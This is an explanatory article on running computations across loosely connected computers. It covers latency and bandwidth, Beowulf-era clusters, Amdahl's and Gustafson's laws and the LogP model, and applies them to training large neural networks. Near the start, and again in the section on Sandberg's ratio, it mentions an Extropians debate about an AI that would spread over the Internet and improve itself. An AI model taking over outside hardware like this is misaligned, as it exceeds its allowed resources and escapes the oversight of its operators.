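# Running One AI on Many Loosely Connected Computers, from Beowulf Clusters to the Internet

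## What does it take for many computers to work as one?

Parallel computing is the use of several processors at the same time on one problem. The processors may share memory inside one computer, or they may belong to separate computers, called nodes, connected by a network. A cluster is a set of nodes in one place that share a fast local network and work as a single machine. Most of the world's supercomputers are clusters, according to the parallel computing tutorial of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has its own supercomputers.

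The nodes can be in different cities, or in the homes of people who have never met, with only the public Internet between them. A great many machines are connected this way, and their owners often leave them idle. In 2001 subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, argued over the most ambitious use of such machines, an AI that would use the Internet as its hardware while improving its own design. Whether scattered machines can replace one large machine, for that AI or for less ambitious work, depends mostly on how often the nodes must exchange data and how long each exchange takes.

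### Nodes and messages

A node is a computer. Its processor reads instructions and data from memory, carries out the instructions and writes the results back. A node can be a laptop or a rack of processors with wiring so fast that programmers treat the rack as one unit. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA now has in full production, is a rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do very many arithmetic operations at once and carry out most AI work), each with 288 gigabytes of memory. Each GPU has a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second to the rest of the rack and 0.45 terabytes per second to everything outside it. Data therefore moves nearly seven times faster within the rack than in or out of it, and the other boundaries a large computation has to cross slow data even more.

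Nodes send messages because a processor can normally read only the memory of its own node. If a calculation on one node uses a number that another node has just produced, it must wait for that number to arrive over the network. Many programs also synchronize their nodes at certain points, combining the results so that all nodes continue from the same state. The faster nodes must then wait for the slowest to finish.

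### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, however short it is. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Engineers usually quote bandwidth in bits, eight to the byte, so a link of 40 megabits per second (Mbit/s) carries 5 megabytes per second. To a good approximation,

time for a message = latency + size ÷ bandwidth.

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with one more term, a small fixed overhead for sending and receiving.

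A home connection might upload at 40 Mbit/s with a latency of 35 milliseconds, close to what the speed-test service SpeedOf.Me found for desktop computers worldwide in the first half of 2026. One byte would take 35 milliseconds to arrive, almost all of it latency, because its size adds only a fifth of a microsecond. One gigabyte would take 200 seconds, and the latency would be negligible. Ten times the bandwidth would cut the gigabyte's time to 20 seconds but would not noticeably speed up the byte, which would arrive in half the time only if the latency were halved.

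If a computer instead sends the gigabyte as a billion one-byte messages, each leaving only after the previous one has arrived, the transfer takes more than a year on the same link. Programmers therefore combine small messages into large ones wherever they can. The difficult programs are those in which they can't, because the content of each message depends on the answer to the previous one.

### Independent and tightly coupled work

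Suppose someone wants to find the key to an encrypted message by trying every possible key. A coordinating computer sends each node a range of keys, which takes a few dozen bytes. The node tries the keys in its range, perhaps for hours, and reports whether one of them worked. These tasks are independent because no node uses anything that another node has produced, and the literature often calls such problems "embarrassingly parallel". When nodes work for hours between messages, it hardly matters whether a message takes ten microseconds or ten seconds to arrive, and a thousand equally fast nodes can try the keys almost a thousand times as fast as one.

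A weather forecast is much harder to divide among computers. The program splits the atmosphere into a grid of cells and computes the weather in short time steps. Wind and heat cross the boundaries between cells, so a cell's next values depend on the present values in the cells around it. If each node takes a block of cells, the cells at the block's edges have neighbors on other nodes. After every step, each node must therefore send its edge values to the neighboring nodes and wait for theirs before it can start the next step. A program whose parts must exchange results often to continue is called tightly coupled.

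Two numbers measure what such a program loses. Speedup is the time the program takes on one node divided by the time it takes on many. Efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of nodes, so that 100% means that no node's effort goes to waste. Suppose that one step of the forecast takes a single node one second, and that 100 nodes divide the work evenly and compute for 10 milliseconds each. If their messages take 10 microseconds, the step takes 10.01 milliseconds, for a speedup of 99.9. If the same nodes sit on home connections with a latency of 35 milliseconds, the step takes 45 milliseconds. The speedup falls to 22 and the efficiency to 22%, and this is before counting the time that the edge values need to squeeze through a narrow link. (Speedup has limits even on a perfect network, for reasons that lie in the programs themselves.)

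It is useful to compare the message time with the grain size, the amount of work a node does between messages. The grain size is hours in the key search and 10 milliseconds in the forecast. *Optimizing Parallel Applications for Wide-Area Clusters* (Bal, Plaat and colleagues, 1997) reports measurements from a single local cluster of 64 processors. In a program that looked for the shortest route through a set of cities, each processor sent a request to another about once every 11 milliseconds, and the speedup was 62.9, an efficiency of 98%. In another program, each processor sent a request about every quarter of a millisecond, and the speedup was 25.9, an efficiency of 40%. The rate of requests is only a rough guide to efficiency because the size and pattern of the messages also matter.

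Programmers have some control over grain size. A cubic block of weather cells with 10 cells to a side has 1,000 cells to compute and about 600 edge values to send. A block with 100 cells to a side has a million cells and about 60,000 edge values, so a node does ten times as much work for each value it sends. But larger blocks require either fewer nodes or a larger problem.

### Three kinds of network

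Bonato and colleagues put the latency between nodes inside a data center at 1 to 50 microseconds and the bandwidth at 200 to 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that latency rises with distance in Meta's clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Compared with latency within a rack, it is 7 times as high between racks, 15 times as high between zones of a building and 30 times as high between buildings.

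A company with several sites can connect them with private optical fiber. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through glass. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, therefore estimates a one-way latency of 24 milliseconds over 4,800 kilometers. Microsoft publishes measured round-trip times between the data center regions on its own network. In June 2025 the median was 7 milliseconds between its two British regions, a little over 70 between the eastern and western United States, and 79 between the eastern United States and southern Britain. One-way latency is about half of each figure.

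Bandwidth between sites depends largely on money. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, and Epoch AI estimates that connecting 23 American sites with links of thirty times that capacity would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Spending more cannot reduce latency below the limit set by the speed of light. For this reason, Bal and colleagues expected in 1997 that the latency gap between local and long-distance networks would persist.

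Household connections upload more slowly than they download, which can limit a node in a shared computation because it has to send as well as receive. SpeedOf.Me's desktop figures are 92 Mbit/s for downloads and 39 for uploads. Ookla, another speed-testing company, reports uploads of 19 to 70 Mbit/s across six British home providers in the first half of 2026. AT&T's fiber service in the United States is much faster, with a median upload of 321 Mbit/s, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*. Fiber can also reduce latency. TelecomLead's *U.S. Municipal Broadband Networks Deliver Faster Upload Speeds and Strong Fiber Performance* gives 8 to 9 milliseconds for one city-owned fiber network and 22 to 24 for its cable competitor.

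| Setting | Latency | Bandwidth | Time for one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between nodes in a data center | 1–50 microseconds | 200–800 Gbit/s | 10–40 milliseconds |
| Between sites on private fiber | about 4–40 milliseconds | up to 200,000 Gbit/s on one ocean cable | little more than the latency, for an owner with the whole cable |
| Between households | about 10–50 milliseconds | 0.02–0.3 Gbit/s for uploads | 25 seconds to 7 minutes |

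Moving from a data center to private fiber raises latency about a thousandfold, but bandwidth can stay as high as the owner is willing to pay for. Household connections have similar latency to private fiber but far less bandwidth. A company with distant sites therefore mainly has to deal with high latency, while volunteers at home have to deal with both high latency and low bandwidth.

### Training and running a neural network

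Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. In each training step, a computer runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the outputs were from the right ones. It then works back through the chain (the backward pass, about twice as much arithmetic) to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, which the computer uses to adjust the parameters before it takes the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language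 model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 such steps. The simplest way to spread the work is to give every node a full copy of the model, called a replica, and a share of each batch. The nodes must then combine their gradients before any of them can begin the next step, which makes training a tightly coupled program with very large messages. Epoch AI calculates that a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 8 days over home connections with uploads of 60 Mbit/s.

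Inference is the use of a trained model to produce output. It requires only the forward pass, and the parameters stay fixed. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Answers to different users are independent tasks, so a node with room for the whole model can serve its own users without exchanging data with other nodes. If the model is too large for one node and several nodes hold parts of it, they must exchange data during every forward pass. Si and colleagues describe these messages as small or medium in size, a few megabytes per operation in one common design, and they need to arrive quickly.

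How much a slower network harms training varies a lot between models. Bonato and colleagues recorded real training runs and computed how long a step would take on other networks. For xAI's Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs, a step grows from about 11 seconds to 31 when the latency between nodes rises from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, which is less than the latency between two cities. On 16 GPUs the same change adds less than 0.3% to the step time. Lower bandwidth makes little difference to Grok-1, but a step of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama takes nearly 30 times as long at 20 Gbit/s as at 200. Even 20 Gbit/s is about 500 times the speed of an ordinary home upload. These calculations keep each program's pattern of messages as its engineers set it up for a fast local network. A training program with larger grains, designed from the start for slow links, might lose much less.

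## Can ordinary computers replace a supercomputer?

In the early 1990s, a scientist whose problem was too big for a desktop computer needed time on a supercomputer, which cost millions of dollars and had many users. A leading design, the massively parallel processor, linked many chips of the same class as those in workstations (fast desktop computers for scientists and engineers) with a fast network that the manufacturer had designed for that machine. Some researchers therefore asked whether they could buy ordinary computers and supply the network themselves.

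### Why mass-market machines were catching up

The goal of the Networks of Workstations project at Berkeley was to turn all the computers in a building into one large machine. *A Case for NOW (Networks of Workstations)* (Anderson, Culler and Patterson, 1994) reported that performance per dollar was improving by 80% a year for workstations but only 20–30% for supercomputers. At those rates, workstations would improve tenfold relative to supercomputers in about six or seven years.

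PCs had a cost advantage over supercomputers mainly because they sold in larger numbers, which spread the cost of development over more buyers. The computer designer Gordon Bell had a rule of thumb that doubling the volume cuts the unit cost to 90% of what it was. PCs outsold supercomputers by about 30,000 to 1, or roughly fifteen doublings, which implies a cost advantage of about five to one. For some parts the gap was wider. In January 1994 a megabyte of memory cost $40 for a PC and $600 for a Cray supercomputer.

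Custom machines also reached the market late. Their designers had to choose a processor and then build everything around it, so a massively parallel machine typically appeared one to two years after a workstation with a comparable chip. When processors improve by 50% a year, a machine delayed by two years has less than half the speed it would have with current processors.

The obstacle was the network, because a traditional Ethernet was a shared cable that could carry only one packet at a time, however many computers were on it. A switch gives different pairs of computers separate paths, so total bandwidth grows with the number of machines. Anderson and colleagues estimated how much this would speed up a program that simulates air pollution over Los Angeles. The workstation clusters in their comparison were hypothetical, and they calculated running times with a formula whose predictions for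 the computation had come within 30% of measurements on three real machines.

| Machine | Predicted time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cray C-90, 16 processors | 27 seconds | $30 million |
| Intel Paragon, 256 processors | 46 seconds | $10 million |
| 256 workstations on one shared Ethernet | 27,374 seconds | $4 million |
| The same with a switched network | 2,211 seconds | $5 million |
| The same, with files spread over all the workstations' disks | 205 seconds | $5 million |
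| The same, with faster message software | 21 seconds | $5 million |

Overhead, the time a processor spends preparing a message or handling one that arrives, can matter more than bandwidth. When the Berkeley group replaced Ethernet with a switched network between two workstations, bandwidth rose from 9 to 78 Mbit/s, but the fixed delay for each message also rose, from 456 to 626 microseconds. In a week of traffic from the department's file servers, 95% of the messages were shorter than 200 bytes. For that traffic, the switched network would have brought only a 20% improvement, despite having more than eight times the bandwidth.

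The group also hoped to use machines while their owners were away. It logged activity on 53 workstations for two months and found that over 60% of them were free all the time, even during the day. In a simulation, jobs from a 32-node supercomputer ran only 10% slower on 64 workstations that people were also using. The group assumed that all the machines would belong to a single organization, because anyone who takes control of a workstation can corrupt the work on it.

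### The first Beowulf

At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker chose cheaper computers and didn't share them with office workers. Cohen (1999), in *Computing with Beowulf*, says they wanted a $50,000 machine for processing satellite data that ran at one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Ridge, Becker and colleagues, in *Beowulf*, explain that a typical workstation lacked the disk space for these data sets, so scientists had to repeatedly fetch the same files from a shared server. A machine with a disk on every node could store the data locally for a whole working session.

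The first Beowulf, in 1994, had 16 nodes, each a PC with a 100 MHz Intel DX4 processor and two network cards for 10 Mbit/s Ethernet. Every node ran its own copy of Linux, an operating system with no license fee. Becker, who already wrote network drivers for Linux, could change how it handled the network because its source code was open. Programs exchanged data through PVM or MPI, two libraries for sending and receiving messages. A program that used either library could run on a later Beowulf with different processors and a different network.

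Merkey writes in *Beowulf History* that the DX4 processor was too fast for a single Ethernet and that switches were still expensive. Becker's solution was channel bonding, which makes several Ethernets behave as one. *A Design Study of Alternative Network Topologies for the Beowulf Parallel Workstation*, by Reschke, Sterling and colleagues, describes the method. Two separate cables ran to all 16 nodes, and the two network cards in each node had the same hardware address. A sending node alternated packets between its two cards until their queues were full, then sent the rest through whichever card had room. The receiving node labeled every packet as if it had come through the first card. Programs could therefore use the two networks as one with twice the bandwidth, and the only extra work for the processor was choosing a queue.

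Even so, 16 nodes had to share 20 Mbit/s, about half of what one household can upload today. Reschke and colleagues used the same cards but arranged the nodes in a four-by-four grid and gave each row and column its own Ethernet, eight in all. This quadrupled the total bandwidth in theory, but each node could reach only six others directly. Messages to the remaining nine had to pass through a node in between.

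They then had up to seven pairs of nodes send messages back and forth simultaneously. When both members of each pair were on the same cable, total throughput was almost four times that of the original network. Pairs without a common cable gained less, because every packet occupied two cables and the node in the middle had to receive it, copy it and send it on. Channel bonding still worked better for light traffic, such as a single file copy. When the researchers combined bonding with switches between the cables, throughput unexpectedly fell.

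The first Beowulf ran applications at about 50 megaflops, a twentieth of the target. Faster parts made up the difference within two years. In 1996 two machines with 16 Pentium Pro processors and 100 Mbit/s Fast Ethernet, one at Los Alamos National Laboratory and one at Caltech, each reached a gigaflop for about $50,000. As Fast Ethernet switches became affordable, channel bonding became less necessary.

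### Loki and Avalon

The parts for Loki, the Los Alamos machine, had a list price of just over $51,000, according to Hill in *I'm Not Going to Pay a Lot for This Supercomputer!*. Each node had direct cables to four others and a fifth connection to a switch. Hyglac, its Caltech counterpart, connected all 16 of its nodes to one switch. Loki mainly simulated how gravity gathers matter into galaxies. Over ten days it followed 9.75 million particles at an average of 879 megaflops. At a conference in 1996, the two teams joined their machines with $3,000 of extra network parts, and the 32 nodes ran a similar simulation at 2.19 gigaflops. Per processor, this was more than twice as fast as a Cray T3D and almost as fast as an IBM SP-2.

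The program simulates gravity, in which every particle pulls on every other. It avoids most of the work of calculating these pulls by treating a distant group of particles as a single body. Each node therefore needs detailed data mostly about nearby particles and only summaries of the rest, which reduces the data sent over the slow network. Ridge and colleagues report that the code, which came from an earlier supercomputer, ran on the clusters after a simple recompile.

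Avalon, the next Los Alamos cluster, started running in April 1998, three days after its 70 nodes arrived. Each node had a 533 MHz Alpha processor and a Fast Ethernet card, and the machine cost $152,175. In September its builders doubled it to 140 nodes, bringing the total cost to $313,082. The paper *Avalon*, by Warren, Hagberg and colleagues, lists the price of every part, and the switches come to about 13% of the total.

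The 70-node Avalon ran Loki's galaxy simulation 7.7 times as fast as Loki, for three times the price. It also simulated a shock wave passing through 60 million atoms, which took 332 hours at an average of about 9 gigaflops. After Avalon was expanded to 140 nodes, the atom simulation reached 30 gigaflops and the galaxy simulation 18. In June 1998 Avalon became the first Linux cluster on the TOP500, a list that ranks the world's fastest computers by Linpack, a program that solves a large set of equations. In November the 140-node version ranked 113th, with 48.6 gigaflops out of a theoretical 149, so two-thirds of the processors' capacity went unused on this test.

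Route Fifty's *70 CPUs add up to big power* quotes the chief architect, Michael Warren, as saying the smaller Avalon came within a factor of two or three of the speed of 64-processor supercomputers that cost $1 million or more. That made it a good bargain, but it was still slower, and the result came from programs that suited the machine.

The best results came from programs that communicated least. Goddard's HIVE cluster had 128 Pentium Pro processors and cost $210,000. It divided a satellite image into regions of similar land in 1.4 hours, while 512 processors of a Cray T3E took 1.8 hours. Cohen attributes the difference to the larger caches of the HIVE's processors and to an algorithm that needed very little communication. Another user gave each of 96 processors a different model of the universe to test. The tests were independent, and the study took little more than a day on the HIVE.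 It would have taken three months on the researcher's workstation.

### What the buyers gave up

Ridge and colleagues acknowledged the drawbacks. Commodity networks had relatively long latencies and modest bandwidth, and the owners had to maintain the machine themselves. The nodes did not share memory, so the programmer had to write an explicit message whenever one node needed a number from another, and a good program had to keep each processor busy while messages were on their way. Software can imitate shared memory by fetching blocks of data from other nodes when a program asks for them, but the speed of the network still limits each fetch.

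Anderson and colleagues' figures for the Thinking Machines CM-5, a massively parallel computer from the early 1990s, add up to about 7 microseconds for a short message, including the work at both ends. A decade later, a short message took at least 79 microseconds on the Space Simulator, a 294-processor successor to Avalon with Gigabit Ethernet. Warren, Fryer and Goda (2003), in *The Space Simulator*, compared this $484,000 machine with ASCI Q, a supercomputer at the same laboratory. With 64 processors each, the cluster ran at 44% to 136% of ASCI Q's speed on six benchmark programs. With 256 processors and larger problems, it ran at 48% to 78% of ASCI Q's speed on five of them.

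The program that had beaten ASCI Q on 64 processors, a Fourier transform in which every node exchanges data with every other, fell from 136% to 73%. A likely cause is the cluster's switch, which served the nodes in groups of 16. In tests, the link between groups carried only about 6 Gbit/s, less than half of what 16 nodes could send. But the network can't explain every gap. Several of the benchmarks slowed almost in proportion when the team slowed the memory inside a node, so memory was also a weakness of ordinary PCs.

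By 2004, buyers who needed a better network could get one. Myrinet was among the first networks designed for clusters. The sending node writes the whole route into each packet, so the switches can be simple. Programs bypass the operating system when they send data, which reduces overhead. *Cluster Interconnect Overview* (Bode, Hill and Benjegerdes, 2004) measured Myrinet and its competitors between pairs of PCs.

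| Network | Latency | Measured bandwidth | Price per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabit Ethernet | 31 microseconds | 0.9 Gbit/s | $150–750 |
| Myrinet, one port | 6–7 microseconds | 1.9 Gbit/s | $850–1,737 |
| SCI | 4 microseconds | 1.8 Gbit/s | $1,095–1,595 |
| Quadrics | 2–3 microseconds | 6.4 Gbit/s | $2,400–4,078 |

InfiniBand was then just reaching the market. Its latency was similar to Myrinet's and its bandwidth was up to 6.8 Gbit/s, but its software was still unreliable. A Space Simulator node cost $888 without its network, so Quadrics would have cost about three to five times as much per node as the computer itself. The expense wouldn't have been worthwhile for every program. In a small test with a quantum chemistry program, Bode and colleagues found similar running times on all the networks as long as the processors weren't overloaded.

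Even an ordinary network had become a large part of a cluster's cost. Network cards and switches made up 44% of the price of the Space Simulator, and the switches alone made up 38%, about three times their share in Avalon. The Swedish supercomputer center NSC chose SCI for its Monolith cluster, and the network accounted for 40% of the hardware cost of a compute node, according to NSC's *Parallel jobs or single-processor jobs?*. On the same page, NSC advises people who mostly run single-processor jobs to buy a slower network, or to try the underused PCs in their own organization before buying a cluster.

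### What became of the idea

Clusters replaced traditional supercomputers. The Space Simulator was the 85th fastest computer in the world in 2002, and the first machine on the TOP500 to cost less than a dollar per megaflop. By then, manufacturers had adopted the design. Warren and colleagues estimated that a home-built cluster gave about twice the performance of a commercial one for the same money, compared with a typical factor of ten five years earlier. The Berkeley group had predicted that networked computers would replace supercomputers, but it expected the  machines on people's desks to do the work. Supercomputer centers instead use rooms full of dedicated nodes.

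An AI data center has the same basic structure as Avalon, with separate nodes that exchange messages through switches, but its network is far from ordinary. Bonato and colleagues give 200 to 800 Gbit/s as the typical speed between nodes, which is 2,000 to 8,000 times that of Avalon's Fast Ethernet and roughly 30 to 125 times that of Quadrics in 2004. Latency has changed much less, and the range they give, 1 to 50 microseconds, covers every network in the 2004 table.

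Owners who train large neural networks have a reason to pay for that bandwidth, because nodes that train replicas of a model have to exchange gradients at every step. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it once would take over three hours on one of Avalon's Fast Ethernet links, but 5.6 seconds at 200 Gbit/s and 1.4 seconds at 800 Gbit/s.

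## Why does adding computers stop helping?

When Avalon solved the equations of the Linpack test on 140 nodes, two-thirds of its processors' capacity went unused. A slow network can cause such a loss, but even if messages took no time, most programs would gain less from each new node than from the one before, because some of their steps have to happen one after another.

### Amdahl's law

At a 1967 conference, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against colleagues who expected the next great advances to come from connecting many computers. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs managed data, which he called "housekeeping". That share had barely changed in ten years, and the work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose system might halve it,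 but Amdahl thought it very unlikely that anyone could cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Real problems also have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, which Amdahl expected to slow a parallel machine by another factor of three to ten.

The paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries Amdahl's name is easy to derive. Suppose a program takes one hour on one node. A share s of that hour is serial, meaning that only one node can work at a time, and the rest divides evenly among p nodes. On p nodes the program then takes s + (1 − s)/p hours, so

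speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/p).

As p grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but s stays the same, so the speedup can never exceed 1/s. If 1% of the program is serial, 100 nodes run it 50 times as fast as one node. With 1,024 nodes the speedup is 91, and with a million it is still below 100.

Amdahl also argued against multiple processors on economic grounds. In the statistics of the time, performance rose with the square of a computer's cost, so twice the hardware in a single machine should give four times the speed. Two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and would be only 1.8 times as fast, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at once. This argument no longer held by the 1990s, when mass-market PCs offered more performance per dollar than large machines, but the formula still applies because it doesn't depend on prices.

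### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs' serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,021 for a calculation of stresses in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow.

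The researchers had given the larger machine larger problems. Gustafson argued that people with more processors rarely run the same problem faster. They choose a finer grid or add detail, and the running time stays about the same. Loading the program and other serial steps take as long as before, while the parallel work grows with the number of processors. Let s′ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. A single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)p times as long for the enlarged problem, so

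scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)p.

With s′ at 1% and 1,024 processors, this comes to 1,014 instead of 91. The single-processor time in the comparison is hypothetical.

The two formulas are consistent with each other. Suppose a run takes an hour on 1,024 processors, including 36 seconds of serial work. One processor would need six weeks for the same problem, and 36 seconds is only about 0.001% of six weeks. With that value for s, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,014. A program's serial share therefore depends on the size of the problem.

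Gustafson's reply helps people who want a larger simulation, but not people who want today's forecast sooner. Even a larger simulation can run into a serial limit. A weather forecast with cells half as wide has eight times as many cells, so it needs eight times as many nodes to compute each time step as quickly as before. But smaller cells generally require shorter time steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one, so the run takes about twice as long.

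Engineers now measure programs both ways, calling it "strong scaling" when the problem size is fixed and "weak scaling" when it grows with the machine. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports a strong-scaling efficiency of about 80% on 4,096 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The team's main bottleneck was communication, which neither formula includes. If serial work had caused the entire loss, Amdahl's formula would put the serial share at about 0.006%.

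### When another node costs more than it saves

In Amdahl's formula an extra node may be nearly useless, but it never does any harm. Once messages take time, it can.

Take a program with 1,000 seconds of work, none of it serial, in 1,000 rounds. In every round each node contacts every other node in turn, and each contact takes t seconds. The total time on p nodes is

T(p) = 1000/p + 1000·t·(p − 1) seconds.

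Adding a node to p nodes saves about 1000/p² seconds of computing and adds 1000·t seconds of messages. These two amounts are equal when p² = 1/t, so the best number of nodes is about 1/√t. At that point the program spends half its time computing and half communicating, and the speedup is about half the number of nodes.

In 1997, Bal and colleagues measured that a request and its reply took 40 microseconds within a cluster and 2.7 milliseconds between clusters at two Dutch universities. Between continents, 100 milliseconds is a reasonable estimate.

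| Time per contact | Best number of nodes | Speedup | Number of nodes that is no faster than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 microseconds | 158 | 79 | 25,000 |
| 2.7 milliseconds | 19 | 10 | 370 |
| 100 milliseconds | 3 | 1.9 | 10 |

With 100 milliseconds per contact, ten nodes compute for 100 seconds and exchange messages for 900, so they take the same 1,000 seconds as a single computer. A hundred nodes would take 9,910 seconds, almost ten times as long. A faster network raises the best number of nodes, but contacts have to be four times as fast to double it.

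Gustafson's remedy works here too. If each round contains 100 times as much work, the best number of nodes at 100 milliseconds rises from 3 to 32, and the speedup rises from 1.9 to 16.

A better pattern of messages can also help, because the nodes often need only a combined result, such as the sum of one number from each node. They can then form pairs and swap numbers, so that both nodes in a pair have the sum for two. Next, each node swaps sums with a node from another pair, and both have the sum for four. Each swap doubles the number of nodes a sum covers, so 1,024 nodes need ten swaps per round instead of 1,023 contacts. The messages in each round now take t·log₂(p) seconds.

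If a swap takes as long as a contact did, the best speedup at a latency of 40 microseconds rises from 79 to about 1,600, reached with 16,384 nodes. At 2.7 milliseconds, it rises from 10 to 39, with 256 nodes. At 100 milliseconds, it rises only from 1.9 to 2.4, with 8 nodes, because even three swaps per round add up to 300 seconds over the whole run. With 1,024 nodes at this latency, the program would take one second longer than on a single computer.

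If a node can swap data with only one other node at a time, each swap can at most double the number of nodes whose data has reached a given node, so no pattern needs fewer swaps. A tree is less useful when every node needs different data from each of the others, as in the Fourier transform that slowed down on the Space Simulator. The messages can't be merged into a single sum, so they grow as they move through the tree.

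Real programs run less smoothly than these formulas suggest. According to *When Scaling Fails* (2026), GPU training jobs often speed up well on a few nodes, but then the gains level off and the time per step starts to vary. Adding nodes makes it more likely that one slow node or congested link will hold up all the others.

### Latency, overhead and gap

The t in the example combines several delays with different causes. LogP, a model of parallel computers from the early 1990s, separates them. Culler, Karp and colleagues (1996), in *LogP*, describe a machine with four numbers:

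- L, the latency, is an upper bound on the time a short message spends in the network.
- o, the overhead, is the time a processor spends sending or receiving a message, during which it can do nothing else.
- g, the gap, is the shortest time between two messages that a processor sends, or between two that it receives. Its reciprocal, 1/g, is the processor's bandwidth in messages per second.
- P is the number of processors.

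A short message takes 2o + L from start to finish. The network can hold about L/g messages from or to any one processor, and a processor that tries to send more has to wait.

Overhead keeps the processor busy, but during latency, while a message travels, the processor can do other work or send more messages. In the example at 100 milliseconds per contact, each node waited for a reply before it contacted the next. If it instead sends its data to all the others without waiting, the latency delays it only once per round. With a latency of 50 milliseconds each way and an overhead of 10 microseconds at each end, communication takes about 50 milliseconds per round plus 20 microseconds for each of the other nodes, assuming that the gap is no longer than the overhead. The best number of nodes becomes 224, and the speedup rises from 1.9 to 17. No number of nodes can bring it to 20, because the latency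 alone adds up to 50 seconds over 1,000 rounds.

Culler and his co-authors point out that not all the numbers matter in every program. Programmers can ignore bandwidth if a program communicates rarely, and latency if it sends long streams of messages. The best tree for spreading data to all processors is lopsided, because a processor that gets the data early has time to pass it to more processors than one that gets it late. On the CM-5, a schedule that gave every processor a balanced flow of messages was ten times as fast as a naive one. In a test of parallel sorting on 32 to 512 processors, measured times were 9% above the model's predictions when each processor had little data and 37% above when it had a lot.

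In *Effects of Communication Latency, Overhead, and Bandwidth in a Cluster Architecture*, Martin, Vahdat and colleagues (1997) built a cluster of workstations in which they could worsen each source of communication delay separately. Overhead slowed programs the most. Raising it from 3 to 103 microseconds on 32 processors slowed them by up to a factor of 60. On 16 processors, an extra 100 microseconds slowed them by up to a factor of 30, according to Culler's December 1996 summary of the work. The programs were also sensitive to the number of messages per second that a processor could send, but surprisingly tolerant of higher latency and of fewer bytes per second. Most slowed down linearly as overhead or the minimum time between messages increased.

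These results make sense for a local cluster, where a processor often has enough other work to fill the short time a message is in transit. Over long distances the wait is thousands of times as long, and a tightly coupled program soon runs out of other work. Latency can also add up within one building. The Apertus team found that many small exchanges in its training software, each with a fixed latency, slowed the run even though it had spare bandwidth. Merging gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones reduced the problem.

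### The speed of light

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, which sets a minimum latency that no spending can lower. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometers away along the surface, so a message takes at least about 100 milliseconds to get there and a reply takes another 100. In 100 milliseconds, a 3 GHz processor goes through 300 million clock cycles, each long enough for at least one simple operation.

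Real cables are longer than the shortest path because on land they mostly follow railways, highways and pipelines, and at sea they go around fishing grounds and earthquake zones (Brodsky, *It's Time To Learn About Latency*, 2025). *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb from earlier measurements, in which the one-way delay is 2.1 times the straight-line distance divided by the speed of light in fiber. For 4,000 kilometers, roughly the width of the United States, this gives 41 milliseconds, compared with a minimum of 20. In the paper's own data from several large networks, the length of the cable routes did not always account for the delay.

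Fetching data over the Internet usually takes more than one crossing, since a computer may have to look up an address and open a connection first. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2015) found that latencies were typically more than ten times the minimum set by the speed of light, and often more than a hundred times. Much of the delay on today's Internet is therefore avoidable in principle.

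The minimum travel time can fall a little. In hollow-core fiber, light travels mostly through air or a vacuum, and Physics World reports that signals move 45% faster than in standard glass. Microsoft is bringing this fiber into large-scale production for its data centers, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Microsoft Scales Up Hollow Core Fiber Production* (2026). At that speed, a message would reach the far side of the Earth in about 68 milliseconds, or 200 million processor cycles. Light in a vacuum would take 67 milliseconds over the same route.

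### Sandberg's ratio

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, used a single number to compare a system's delays with its processing speed. It would later come up in the Extropians' debate about an AI on the Internet. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, defined it as

S = length ÷ (speed × time),

where the length is the size of the system, the speed is that of its signals, and the time is one clock cycle "or other characteristic transition". S is therefore the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. For the human brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 meters, a signal speed of 100 meters per second and a neural cycle of one millisecond, which gives an S of 1. For a microprocessor in 1999, S was between 0.001 and 0.01, so a signal could cross the chip well within one cycle.

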